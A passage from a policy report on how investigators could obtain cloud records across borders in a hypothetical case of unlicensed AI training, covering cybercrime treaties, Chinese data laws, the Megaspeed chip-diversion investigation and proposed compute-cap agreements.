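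Logs again raise a problem of definition, because traffic data must relate to a communication. Article 8 therefore fits records of data moving between two clusters much better than readings of chip use. The invoice may be the best evidence of the run's size that investigators can reliably obtain under either article. Neither article covers the code, the training data or the weights.

A company that rents out chips would have a weaker argument that it falls outside these articles than outside the EU regulation, because the Budapest definition of a service provider does not require data storage.

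Article 9, which applies in emergencies, also covers content. An emergency is a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. Under Article 9, the contact point in Paris asks its counterpart to get the data from the provider, without an MLA request. Article 10 keeps the formal request but requires each state to have someone on duty at all hours to deal with it. Police who believed that a customer was using a rented model to plan a poisoning could use either article, but unlicensed training would not qualify as an emergency.

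The Protocol would also ease the conflict with European data protection law. Each member must treat transfers that follow the Protocol's privacy rules as meeting its own legal requirements for sending personal data abroad. A European provider could then name the engineers behind an account with less risk of breaking the GDPR.

The Protocol is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, and the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* showed only four in November 2026. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists them as Costa Rica, Hungary, Japan and Serbia. France, the United Kingdom and the United States are among the 48 other countries that have signed but not ratified. If a fifth country ratified on 10 December 2026, the Protocol would take effect on 1 April 2027,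 but only among those five countries.

More ratifications seem likely. CADE Project's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* says that between 30 and 40 countries have been changing their laws to match the Protocol. But four ratifications in more than four years is slow. The French investigator cannot use the Protocol with the United States until both countries have ratified it.

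### What the UN convention would add

The UN convention has a narrower rule on evidence. States must help one another collect electronic evidence of the crimes the treaty lists, such as hacking, online fraud and child sexual abuse images, and of any other "serious crime". The text circulated by the Council of the European Union defines a serious crime as one with a maximum sentence of at least four years. According to drafting notes from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), negotiators kept the list of crimes narrow and used the wider category for cooperation on evidence.

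The British offence of making an abuse-image model, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, would qualify, and so would the American crimes of exporting chips without a licence and stealing trade secrets. If the invented French law carried a maximum of three years, the investigator could order usage logs from a provider in the EU but could not rely on the UN convention to get them from a provider outside the EU.

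A state may refuse a request if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, though it may still choose to help. It can also refuse a request that concerns a trivial matter or would harm its sovereignty or security. It need not send personal data if doing so would break its data protection law. It also need not help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request aims to punish someone for their religion, nationality or political opinions. Unlike the Budapest Convention, the convention has no separate exception for political offences.

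The UN convention has no equivalent to Article 7 of the Protocol, so every request for a provider's records goes through the other state, and it sets no fixed deadline for replies. If two states already have an MLAT, its procedures continue to apply unless they agree otherwise. The convention would therefore help most where states have no existing treaty.

The UN Cybercrime Convention is also some way from taking effect. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counts 96 signatories in early December but three of the 40 ratifications the convention needs. The Dutch government's treaty database lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam. France, Britain and China have signed, but the United States has not.

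Two of the three ratifications came with conditions that could limit cooperation. Vietnam declared that it will carry out the convention on the basis of cooperation agreements with other states and the principle of reciprocity, so a country without such an agreement may gain little. Qatar does not consider itself bound by the articles on child sexual abuse images, grooming and intimate images. A British request to Qatar about an abuse-image model might still succeed, because the five-year maximum sentence makes the offence a serious crime even without those articles. But Qatar could object that it has no matching offence.

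### The dispute over the UN convention

The best argument for the treaty is that it could reach countries outside the Budapest Convention. China, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Thailand have all signed it. An investigator with a case in one of these countries now depends on a bilateral treaty, if there is one, or on goodwill. Global Initiative, a research group that studies organised crime, takes the wide range of signatures as a sign that the Western governments most suspicious of the treaty no longer think its risks outweigh its benefits. A signature is weak evidence of that, because it does not oblige a government to ratify.

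Critics fear that governments will use the treaty to pursue their opponents. Russia proposed it and, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* (2026), also wanted it to cover "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities". The negotiators left those crimes out, but governments can still request evidence of them under the rule on serious crimes, because each country sets its own sentences. A government that punishes "extremism" with five years in prison could ask another for the billing records of someone who trained a chatbot to criticise it.

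Supporters can reply that the other state may refuse such a request, and that under Article 6 the convention does not permit the suppression of human rights. France would surely refuse. The reply is weaker when both governments dislike the same people, because neither could refuse for lack of dual criminality and neither would want to use the other grounds for refusal. But such governments can already help each other without a treaty. The convention probably adds the most danger in countries with little legal capacity, where an official might answer a bad request simply because a treaty seems to require it.

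Outside scrutiny could catch some of these cases, but its role under the treaty is uncertain. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that in January governments failed to agree on how civil society groups may take part in meetings of the treaty's members. Some proposals would restrict references to the situation in particular countries. Under such a rule, a group with evidence that a state had used a provider's records to jail a journalist might be unable to name the state.

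The list of crimes could also grow. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate a protocol to the convention, which Propp sees as another opening for Russia to pursue control over information. A country that ratifies the convention would not have to join a later protocol, so this risk is a stronger reason to oppose the protocol than to reject the convention.

### Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates

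Four of the places where a suspect might rent AI chips are not yet bound by either treaty. The table combines the Council of Europe's June 2026 list with signatures recorded in the Dutch treaty database by 29 September.

| Country | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Not a member; no open invitation | Not signed |
| Malaysia | Invited to join, until September 2030 | Signed, not ratified |
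| United Arab Emirates | Not a member; no open invitation | Not signed |
| China | Not a member; no open invitation | Signed, not ratified |

Requests to these countries therefore depend on bilateral or regional treaties and on national law.

Singapore's Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters Act lets it help a country with which it has no treaty, if that country promises to do the same in return. The request goes to the attorney-general, who can apply to a court for a production order against the reseller. The Act requires dual criminality, so the French investigator again needs facts such as a false identity or forged company papers. Singapore has no general law that forbids companies to answer foreign police. Its data protection act covers information about individuals, so it would not by itself stop the reseller from volunteering a corporate customer's invoice, though the reseller's contract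 with the customer might.

Malaysia's 2002 law is similar and also requires dual criminality. Without a treaty, a minister has to issue a special direction before Malaysia can help, which adds a political decision to the legal ones. American prosecutors avoid this step because the United States has had an MLAT with Malaysia since 2009. If Malaysia accepts its invitation to join the Budapest Convention, France and the other members will also have a treaty basis for their requests.

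Dual criminality has become easier to meet in some Malaysian cases. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export advanced American AI chips or ship them through its territory. Someone who sends such chips on without permission may now break both Malaysian and American law, which should satisfy dual criminality under the reasoning in *Grundza*. The permit rule does not help in a French licensing case, because it regulates the movement of chips and not the training.

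The United Arab Emirates matters because its partners plan to build large AI facilities there. In May 2025 it and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. A federal law of 2006 governs international judicial cooperation, and foreign requests go through the justice ministry. France signed an MLA convention with the country in 2007, and the United States signed an MLA treaty with it in 2022. The financial free zones in Dubai and Abu Dhabi have their own commercial and data protection laws, but federal criminal law still applies there, so federal prosecutors have authority over providers based in them.

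Requests for voluntary disclosure are a bad idea in the United Arab Emirates because the penal code punishes people who reveal a secret they learned through their work, unless the law allows it or the person concerned agrees. An employee who emailed a customer's invoice to the police in Paris could risk prosecution.

If an American company runs the machines in any of these three countries, a request to the United States may be enough. The investigator needs the host country's help if a local company holds the records or if she wants a physical inspection, such as a count of the servers in the building.

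### China's approval rule

China requires foreign authorities to use the official route and also forbids companies and individuals to help them outside it. Three overlapping laws apply.

China's International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law of 2018 bars anyone in the country from giving evidence or assistance for a foreign criminal case without the authorities' approval. It also bars foreign investigators from investigating there, so a French officer should not question an engineer in Shanghai by video without permission. Article 36 of the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies unless the authorities approve. The Personal Information Protection Law, passed the same year, applies the same rule to personal information.

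In serious cases, the authorities can fine a company up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) for breaching Article 36 and suspend its business. They can also fine the responsible staff. Under the personal information law, fines for serious violations can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover.

The Chinese ban covers every kind of data, while the American one covers only content. An American provider therefore seems free to volunteer an invoice to the French police, but a provider in China needs approval to send the same invoice.

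Suppose the Singapore reseller had rented its chips from a Chinese company with a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Under a treaty that France and China signed in 2005, the investigator's request would go from the French justice ministry to the Chinese one, which would pass it to the police, prosecutors or courts. China may refuse if the conduct is not a crime under its own law, and it appears to have no offence of unlicensed training. An American request about smuggled chips would probably be less likely to succeed, because China opposes the export controls at issue and could refuse on the ground that helping would harm its interests.

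The logs might at least survive for a while, because China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, twice as long as the 90-day record that AWS shows its customers. For a run from day 0 to day 30, the first entries should be kept until about day 180 and the last until about day 210. The rule may not cover readings of chip use, and without a preservation request the provider may delete everything once the required period ends.

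Even if both countries ratified the UN convention, the Chinese state would still decide whether to approve each request, and the 2005 treaty would still govern the procedure. France would mainly gain a 24-hour contact point in China and a treaty basis for asking for the logs to be preserved. Both could help prevent the logs from being lost while officials consider the request.

If the Chinese provider has an office abroad, the investigator can try to bypass the ministries. American courts have allowed this. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld contempt fines of $50,000 a day against Chinese banks for refusing to produce records for an investigation into the evasion of sanctions on North Korea. The banks argued that Chinese law required the request to go through the MLA agreement between the two countries. The government persuaded the judges that this route was unlikely to work, because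 China had not answered most earlier requests for bank records.

A Chinese cloud company that serves EU customers has to name an office or representative in the EU to receive production orders. If an order concerned data in Inner Mongolia, the company could object that Article 36 forbids disclosure, and a French court would weigh the conflict under the e-Evidence Regulation. The court could uphold the order, but the company's staff in China would face the penalties for obeying it.

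Article 36 and the personal information law apply only to data stored in China, so neither should prevent a Chinese company from producing logs that it keeps in Frankfurt. The 2018 law applies to people and organisations in China wherever the data is stored, so an engineer in Hangzhou who retrieved the Frankfurt logs for the French police might break it. The investigator should address her order to the European subsidiary and ask for records that its own staff can export.

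## The Megaspeed investigation in the United States and Singapore

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. No court has ruled on whether it did, and the case concerns export controls rather than the training of a forbidden model. The case is still a useful test of cross-border cooperation, because two governments investigated the same AI compute provider at the same time and each needed evidence from the other's territory.

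### How two separate investigations met

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after spotting suspicious activity, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Singapore's police and customs service began their own in February 2025. No other country had asked them to, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

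The Commerce Department suspected breaches of American export rules, while Singapore suspected false declarations about the purchase of servers. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and Singapore's police wanted to know whether someone had then sent them to another country, contrary to the companies' declarations.

In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. This required no foreign help because Nvidia is an American company. But Nvidia usually sells its chips to server makers, which sell finished machines to companies like Megaspeed, as Forlini (2026) explains in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*. The server maker may therefore know more about the buyer than Nvidia does.

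On 24 June 2025, American export agents visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport, because she did not live in Singapore and they wanted her to remain available. The Ministry of Home Affairs says Singapore first learned of American interest in Megaspeed from this visit, four months into its own investigation. The US Justice Department then took the lead in the American criminal investigation.

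Singapore's police now needed information from the United States about Supermicro, a California server supplier whose cooperation they had found limited. On 7 July 2025 the police and the Attorney-General's Chambers met American authorities and asked them to help secure the company's cooperation. From September the police repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. By 12 November 2026 Singapore had received only "limited information or assistance" about the company.

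Supermicro has disputed the claim that it offered limited cooperation and said Megaspeed was "never" its customer, according to Gerut (2026) in *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang's friend*.

In February 2026 Singapore's authorities concluded that they had too little evidence to show Alice Huang had committed offences over the declarations. *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (Koh, 2026) reports that they cited the limited information they had received. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving the police inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed, gave back her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

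### What each government says

| | Singapore | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Law it is enforcing | Its own laws on fraud and false declarations; it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls | American export controls |
| Visit of 24 June 2025 | A "voluntary" check by American agents | An on-site check carried out with Singapore's police |
| Help from the other side | Repeated requests about Supermicro brought little | The joint statement mentions the shared check but not Singapore's requests |
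| Criminal charges by 8 December 2026 | Four people and four companies in server cases; Megaspeed not charged | Four people in the related smuggling case; Megaspeed not charged |

Singapore refuses to enforce American export controls, but the ministry says that it does not condone companies that use fraud to get around another country's controls. Singapore's charges against people and companies include fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors added charges of fraud and money laundering in July 2026, according to *Singapore files additional fraud and money laundering charges in Nvidia-linked server case* (Hsiao, 2026).

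The American joint statement appeared five days after Singapore's complaint but did not answer it. The Straits Times had asked American agencies about the complaint. The FBI did not reply, the State Department said it had nothing to add, and the Justice Department pointed to its March charges (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*).

Singapore's ministers have been restrained in public. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, declined to speculate about the Americans' motives and said law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was a little blunter on 24 November: "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming." He also said the two governments were working on a way for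 America to "do its own enforcement", according to *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026). That would presumably let Singapore share information without enforcing American rules itself.

### What an on-site check can find

In an end-use check, export officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether the goods are at the declared location and whether the buyer uses them as promised. They can count servers, compare serial numbers and ask managers who the customers are. They don't need an MLA request or dual criminality, so a check can be much faster than a request for records. Officials visited Megaspeed the month after the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records.

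This approach is fast, but the officials need the company's consent. A company that wants to keep buying American chips has a strong reason to let them in, though it can still limit what they see.

Nvidia met this problem when it sent staff to a site in Malaysia. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that the staff could not get permission to open the crates, according to Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026). A refusal like this gives investigators a reason to look further, but it does not prove what is in the crates.

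Nvidia responded by refusing to sell to Megaspeed, but accounts differ on when. The U.S. Department of Justice dates the decision to June 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators it was July, Forlini reports, and Teter said he was "certain" it was October. Nvidia acted within weeks of the request for its records if the government's date is right, or after about five months if Teter's is.

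A check can also mislead inspectors if a company stages fake servers. In the related smuggling case, dummy servers allegedly stood in for real ones that the conspirators had already shipped to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). An inspector who only counts machines might miss this, but asking the company to run a test program on randomly chosen machines would probably expose it, because a replica cannot do the computing. Usage logs and electricity bills would help too, although the company might also forge its logs.

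Neither government has published what its officials found at Megaspeed. The company says it cooperated with American inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full list of serial numbers and locations would be valuable evidence, but investigators would want to check a sample themselves because Megaspeed is paying for the count.

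### The smuggling charges

The March 2026 indictment named Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a former sales manager there; and Ting-Wei Sun, a former contractor. On 8 December prosecutors added Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company. They now allege that the conspirators diverted servers partly "on Behalf of Megaspeed and its Customers", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

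Shao allegedly financed the purchases and coordinated shipments to China, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S'pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors value the whole scheme at more than $2.5 billion. Sun pleaded guilty in October, but prosecutors still have to prove their case against the others. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives.

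Supermicro has not been charged either, and blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its controls. Megaspeed did not immediately comment on the new indictment. In November it described its business as "legitimate and lawful".

A supplier's customer records may not show who received its servers. Prosecutors say that Liaw told a broker to use a Japanese front company to buy more than 1,000 Supermicro servers and ship them to Megaspeed (Farrell, 2026, *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*). If that is true, the supplier's invoices might name only the front company, and a police request for invoices made out to Megaspeed might find nothing.

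But Supermicro also says it blocked Megaspeed from its business in February 2025, so it apparently knew the name by then. Singapore's police could have asked Supermicro why it did so and what it had checked. KYC duties would help in such a case only if they required the seller to find out who would ultimately receive the machines.

The published evidence is mostly messages and photographs. In April 2025, for example, Liaw allegedly texted Shao to thank him for "bringing big business". News reports of the indictment do not mention cloud logs, and a diversion charge may not require them.

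Taiwan has opened a third investigation. In June 2026, its investigators raided three firms and the homes of six people over illegal exports of Supermicro servers, according to The Business Times' *Super Micro raided as Taiwan expands chip smuggling probe* (2026).

### Trade restrictions without a conviction

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. Supplying them with goods covered by American export rules now requires a licence, which officials will normally refuse.

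The Commerce Department did not have to prove a crime before adding the companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were diverting advanced chips or would begin to, without finding that any diversion had occurred. The listing can therefore restrict future sales even when investigators lack the foreign records they would need for a trial.

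The listing may make those records harder to get. Before the listing, Megaspeed had a commercial reason to admit inspectors, because it could lose future supplies if it refused. It has now lost most of those supplies. It could still cooperate in the hope of getting off the list, but that is a weaker incentive if it expects its request to be denied.

The listing came four days after the wider American rule on remote access took effect. Both measures give the United States more control over future sales, but neither gives Singapore's police access to Supermicro's records.

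### Which obstacles were legal and which were political

The clearest legal obstacle was territorial. Singapore's police could not search Supermicro's offices in California, and American agents could not search Megaspeed's offices in Singapore. Supermicro also has an office in Singapore, according to Garekar, so the police might have tried a domestic order. As in the OVHcloud case, the question would then have been whether the local office controlled the records held abroad. Nothing public shows whether the police tried this.

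Singapore's police were investigating alleged lies about the servers, so the country's position on foreign export controls was less of an obstacle than it might seem. Dual criminality should therefore not have prevented the United States from helping.

Singapore could also have sent a formal MLA request. Its statement describes a meeting and repeated requests, but it is unclear whether these included one. If Singapore never sent one, part of the delay may have been procedural. Otherwise, the decision lay largely with the Justice Department.

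The department may have had a good investigative reason, rather than a political one, to wait. Sharing records or pressing the company earlier could have alerted suspects before the department charged Supermicro's co-founder in March 2026, eight months after the July meeting. That reason became weaker once the charges were public, although investigators were still building the case against Shao. The wait still hurt Singapore, which returned Alice Huang's passport on 26 February, three weeks before the American arrests.

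Politics played a more visible part after the case became a public scandal. Within days of Singapore's complaint, Teo discussed it with the US deputy secretary of state, and both governments promised to keep talking. This suggests that the case had lacked senior attention, but it does not prove that officials had withheld help for political reasons. The two governments have not announced a joint investigation team, although each had a crime of its own to investigate.

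### What remains unknown about logs and customer files

Neither government's statement mentions a request for Megaspeed's usage logs or customer identity records. Singapore's police needed less foreign help to get them because the company is incorporated there, but public records do not show whether they obtained any or shared them with the Americans. It is also unknown whether anyone asked Megaspeed to preserve its logs before the June visit. Megaspeed is both the provider and a suspect, so such a request would have warned it while it could still delete them.

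If the logs showed that particular servers had run in Malaysia throughout 2025, those servers could not have been in China at the time. The logs might also show customers in China using the machines remotely, which might raise a different legal question. The November rule includes claims about whether earlier remote access of this kind was lawful, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims "contestable". Investigators would need customer records to establish who those users were.

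The replies from other countries are missing too. Singapore says it sought information from the places where the servers ended up, but it doesn't say which governments answered or what they sent. Congress may reveal more about the American investigation. Gioino (2026) reports in *'Troubling and potentially telling'* that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee has asked Nvidia for all its records on Megaspeed, and that a Republican senator wants the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia. Those letters could show what American officials told Nvidia, but probably not why Singapore received so little.

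## Which changes would speed up an AI case

Singapore's police spent 16 months asking for information about one American supplier, and a single slow provider could hold up the hypothetical French case too. At 40 percent utilisation, the investigator in Paris needs records from all three providers to prove that the training run passed 10^25 operations. A reform therefore helps her only if it speeds up access to the slowest provider's records.

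### The invented case, route by route

The table is based on the assumptions that the French offence carries a maximum sentence of at least three years, that the US provider receives EU orders at an office in Dublin, and that the Singapore reseller does little business in Europe. Inside the EU, the European Investigation Order replaces MLA.

| Provider | Route | Records it reaches | Legal time limit | Time seen in practice | What could stop it |
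|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US provider | MLA | Name, invoices, logs | None | About ten months in 2013 | Missing facts, backlog |
| US provider | EU order | Name, invoices, logs | 10 days | No figures yet | A dispute over whether the rules cover chip rental |
| US provider | Direct treaty request | Name, probably invoices | 30 days | None, as the Protocol is not in force | Neither France nor the US has ratified |
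| US provider | Voluntary disclosure | Name, invoices, logs | None | Varies by company | Company policy, contract |
| Singapore reseller | MLA | Whatever the reseller holds | None | Unknown | No matching offence in Singapore |
| Singapore reseller | EU order | Nothing | None | None | Too few ties to the EU |
| Singapore reseller | Direct treaty request | Nothing | None | None | Singapore is outside the Budapest Convention |
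| Singapore reseller | Voluntary disclosure | Name, invoices, any logs | None | Unknown | Contract; the reseller may warn its customer |
| EU provider | European Investigation Order | All records, including content | 120 days | Unknown | No matching offence there |
| EU provider | EU order | All records, including content | 10 days | No figures yet | The chip-rental dispute; a host country without the necessary law |
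| EU provider | Direct treaty request | Name, probably invoices | 30 days | None, as the Protocol is not in force | Ratification |
| EU provider | Voluntary disclosure | Chip-hours, perhaps names | None | Varies by company | Data protection law |

Suppose she sends every request on day 40, ten days after the run ended. The US and EU providers answer their EU orders by day 50. Singapore agrees to help and takes as long as the United States did in 2013, or about 300 days. The requests run side by side, so the delay is the longest of the three:

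delay = max(10, 10, 300) = 300 days

The last records arrive around day 340. Using MLA for the US provider too would have delayed that provider's records by about 290 days, but the case would have taken just as long overall.

She might do better to do without the reseller's records. If utilisation was above about 47 percent, two providers' shares are enough to cross the threshold, and the developer's files on the European machines may show the true figure. The developer has an equal interest in proving that utilisation was 30 percent. According to the text on Lexaris, the EU regulation also lets a suspect or defence lawyer ask for a production order if national law gives the defence that right.

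An investigator may also be able to get the logs from the company that owns the reseller's chips. If that company is American and has an office in Dublin, it can produce the logs within ten days. The investigator then needs only the customer's name from Singapore, which a bank may be able to supply.

If Singapore refuses a request, processing it faster would not produce the records. Refusal is the most likely outcome when the only suspected offence is a licensing one, because Singapore requires dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries.

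### Whether a run in progress is an emergency

Suppose instead that an engineer calls the Paris police on day 20, while the machines are still running. The three clusters will pass 10^25 operations on day 24. If police send an ordinary EU order on day 20, the provider has until day 30, when the run ends, to respond. It must respond to an emergency order within eight hours, so police could identify the customer in time to intervene in the run.

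Each instrument has its own test.

| Instrument | What counts as an emergency | Who judges it first |
|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | An imminent threat to a person's life, physical integrity or safety, or to infrastructure whose loss would cause one | The authority that issues the order |
| Second Additional Protocol | A significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety | The requesting state, then the requested one |
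| US law on voluntary disclosure | Danger of death or serious physical injury that requires disclosure without delay | The provider, in good faith |

The argument for treating a dangerous training run as an emergency is that the last chance to prevent harm may come during training, even if the harm itself is months away. Someone can copy a finished model to a hundred places in an afternoon, and no court order will get every copy back.

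*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes this view furthest. Its draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. If a court accepted that presumption, almost every illegal training run would count as a risk to life, although prosecutors would still have to show that the risk was imminent.

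The first objection is that training a model does not create an "imminent" danger. Training injures nobody, and before anyone is harmed, someone has to finish the model and then misuse it or lose control of it. The amount of computation used in training is also weak evidence of danger. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and none of those had caused anything like the disaster the draft aims to prevent.

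Emergency orders also weaken a safeguard, because the provider hands over the data within eight hours while the host state has up to 96 hours to object. If the host state objects, France must delete the data or restrict their use, but French police may already have read them.

As the rules are now worded, the argument against treating a missing licence as an emergency is stronger. The Council of Europe says the Protocol's emergency procedure is for situations "where lives are at risk". A missing licence does not show such a risk, but evidence of what the customer plans to do could. If the engineer also forwarded messages about trying the model on a hospital's network next week, both European tests would probably be met.

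American law is slightly less strict, because the need for disclosure must be urgent but the danger need not be imminent. This test covers customer records in the U.S. Code (2010) and content in a later copy on FindLaw. A provider that sincerely believed a model would help someone build a weapon could disclose the files before the run ended. But both clauses concern disclosure to American authorities, so the investigator would have to persuade the FBI to ask.

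She also still has the problem that the offence is not complete until day 24. One article of the EU regulation mentions an offence that "is being committed or is likely to be committed", but only to determine whether the host state must receive a copy.

A records request, however fast, cannot stop the computers. Miotti (2023) proposes in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* that states prepare and test plans to halt a run before or immediately after it crosses the limit. A power to suspend the account would suit the French case better than a wider definition of emergency. That power should also require the provider to keep the customer's disks, since ending a rental can erase them.

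### Six changes and the time they would save

Where the table says "inference", no published proposal seems to exist, and the idea follows from how the current rules work.

| Change | Who has proposed it | Time saved in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| A shared definition of the offence | Scher and colleagues, in part | Turns a probable refusal in Singapore into a wait of months |
| No dual criminality for identity records | Inference, from the European Investigation Order | The same, but only for the customer's name |
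| Specialist staff in central authorities | The US office has asked for more staff; AI specialists are an inference | Possibly months per request |
| A standard form for compute records | Inference | One round of questions |
| Automatic preservation on first contact | EU law has it for EU orders; extending it to MLA is an inference | None, but the logs survive |
| Common KYC and retention rules | Egan and Heim for KYC; a common retention period is an inference | Some follow-up requests |

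**A shared definition of the offence** would help the French case most, because it would remove Singapore's reason for refusing. If the United States also adopted the offence, with a maximum sentence of more than a year, an American judge could issue a search warrant for the developer's files, which could establish the utilisation figure.

An agreed limit would also need an agreed way to count operations. Scher et al. and Miotti both set their limit at 10^24 operations. Scher et al. count either the 16-bit equivalent or the total in the format the developer used, whichever is higher. Miotti defines them as 32-bit operations and gives no conversion rule. A developer who trained with 8-bit numbers could therefore exceed Scher et al.'s limit and argue that Miotti's did not apply.

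The EU could take a smaller step by adding unlicensed training to the list of offences for which a host state cannot require that the conduct also be a crime under its own law. The list has 32 categories, including arson and trafficking in hormones, but none is specific to AI. The change would need new legislation and would not affect Singapore.

**A waiver for identity records.** A treaty clause with this waiver would get the investigator a name from Singapore but no proof of how much computing the customer used. The name would be enough if she could get the logs from the chips' owner. Those logs would come from another country and would not need the waiver. Singapore would have to agree to the clause first, and a government that does not enforce other countries' export controls might want to exclude export-control cases.

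**Specialist staff.** The FBI completed its part of a request months faster after it set up a dedicated unit. Propp (2022), in a Lawfare article on the stalled EU-US talks, quotes the US Justice Department admitting that requests had "increased dramatically, straining resources and slowing response times". AI cases are still too rare to justify their own unit. One trained lawyer in each central authority, who could call an engineer, might be enough to spot requests for the wrong logs.

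Staff also need the legal power to act, because an expert on duty at night saves little time if she has to wait for another office to open. At a workshop on the Protocol's emergency procedures, the Council of Europe found that countries differ significantly in what they allow their 24/7 contact points to do.

**A standard form.** Existing paperwork fits a training run poorly. The EU's form for preservation orders, for example, has boxes for phone handset numbers, SIM unlock codes and voicemail. For hosting services, the options are "logfiles", "tickets" and "other". An investigator who wants chip counts or chip usage data has to describe them herself, and if a provider asks her to clarify, the ten-day limit does not apply until she answers.

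The form also lists "purchase history" as traffic data, although the regulation counts "billing and payment data" as subscriber data. A provider could therefore argue that an investigator can obtain an itemised invoice for 4,096 chips only with a judge's approval and only for an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The investigator has the better argument, since the definition is in the regulation itself, but the dispute could delay her by weeks.

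A better form would ask for:

- the type and number of chips, and the region where they ran;
- start and stop times, with the time zone;
- readings of chip use, and how often the provider took them;
- data moved to and from other sites;
- the names of any reseller and of the company that owns the chips.

The European Commission can amend the EU forms itself, so this is probably the quickest of the six changes to make. If central authorities adopted the same list for MLA, they could also avoid a round of questions between Paris and Washington.

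**Automatic preservation.** A provider that receives an EU production order must preserve the data at once. If the order is too vague to carry out, the provider must still preserve what it can. MLA has no equivalent when a state first makes contact. If it did, the first message from Paris to any central authority would trigger a preservation demand lasting until someone answered the request. In the earlier example, the log that might disappear on day 220 would still exist on day 240.

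Under an automatic freeze, a weak request could keep a customer's data frozen for years. A rule could require the requesting state to confirm every six months that the case is still open, and could limit the freeze to account records and logs.

If Singapore's reply arrives on day 340, a log kept for 90 days will already have been deleted unless somebody preserved it. A one-year minimum would keep the first entry until day 365. A general duty to keep logs would face strong opposition in Europe, where in 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive on retaining everyone's telephone and internet records. A duty limited to rentals of more than, say, 1,000 AI chips would affect far fewer people and reveal little about their private lives.

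The KYC rules that Egan and Heim proposed would save time after the providers reply. If all three had recorded the same beneficial owner, the investigator could connect the accounts without sending further requests to banks and company registers.

An EU-US agreement on direct requests, which Propp recommends, would help in this case by letting her get the developer's files directly from the US provider. It would not speed up the reseller's reply, but if the files showed a utilisation above 47 percent, she could prove the offence without evidence from Singapore.

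### What draft AI agreements offer

Both Miotti and Scher et al. wrote their drafts to prevent dangerous training rather than to help prosecutors, so they rely mainly on tracking chips and inspecting sites.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Each state would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days.

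All three clusters in the invented case would be in that register, and the run would be more than twelve times the ban's limit. Inspectors should notice it long before a French prosecutor could send a request. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, but it would not have to name the customers who rent them, so a prosecutor would still need the reseller's records.

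The draft anticipates cases split between countries. Its rules on research forbid states from helping with prohibited work in any way, including by hosting it. The commentary describes, for example, a company in one country whose employee in a second operates chips in a third. Each of the three states would have to stop the part on its own territory. If all three made the conduct a crime, they would largely meet the dual criminality requirement.

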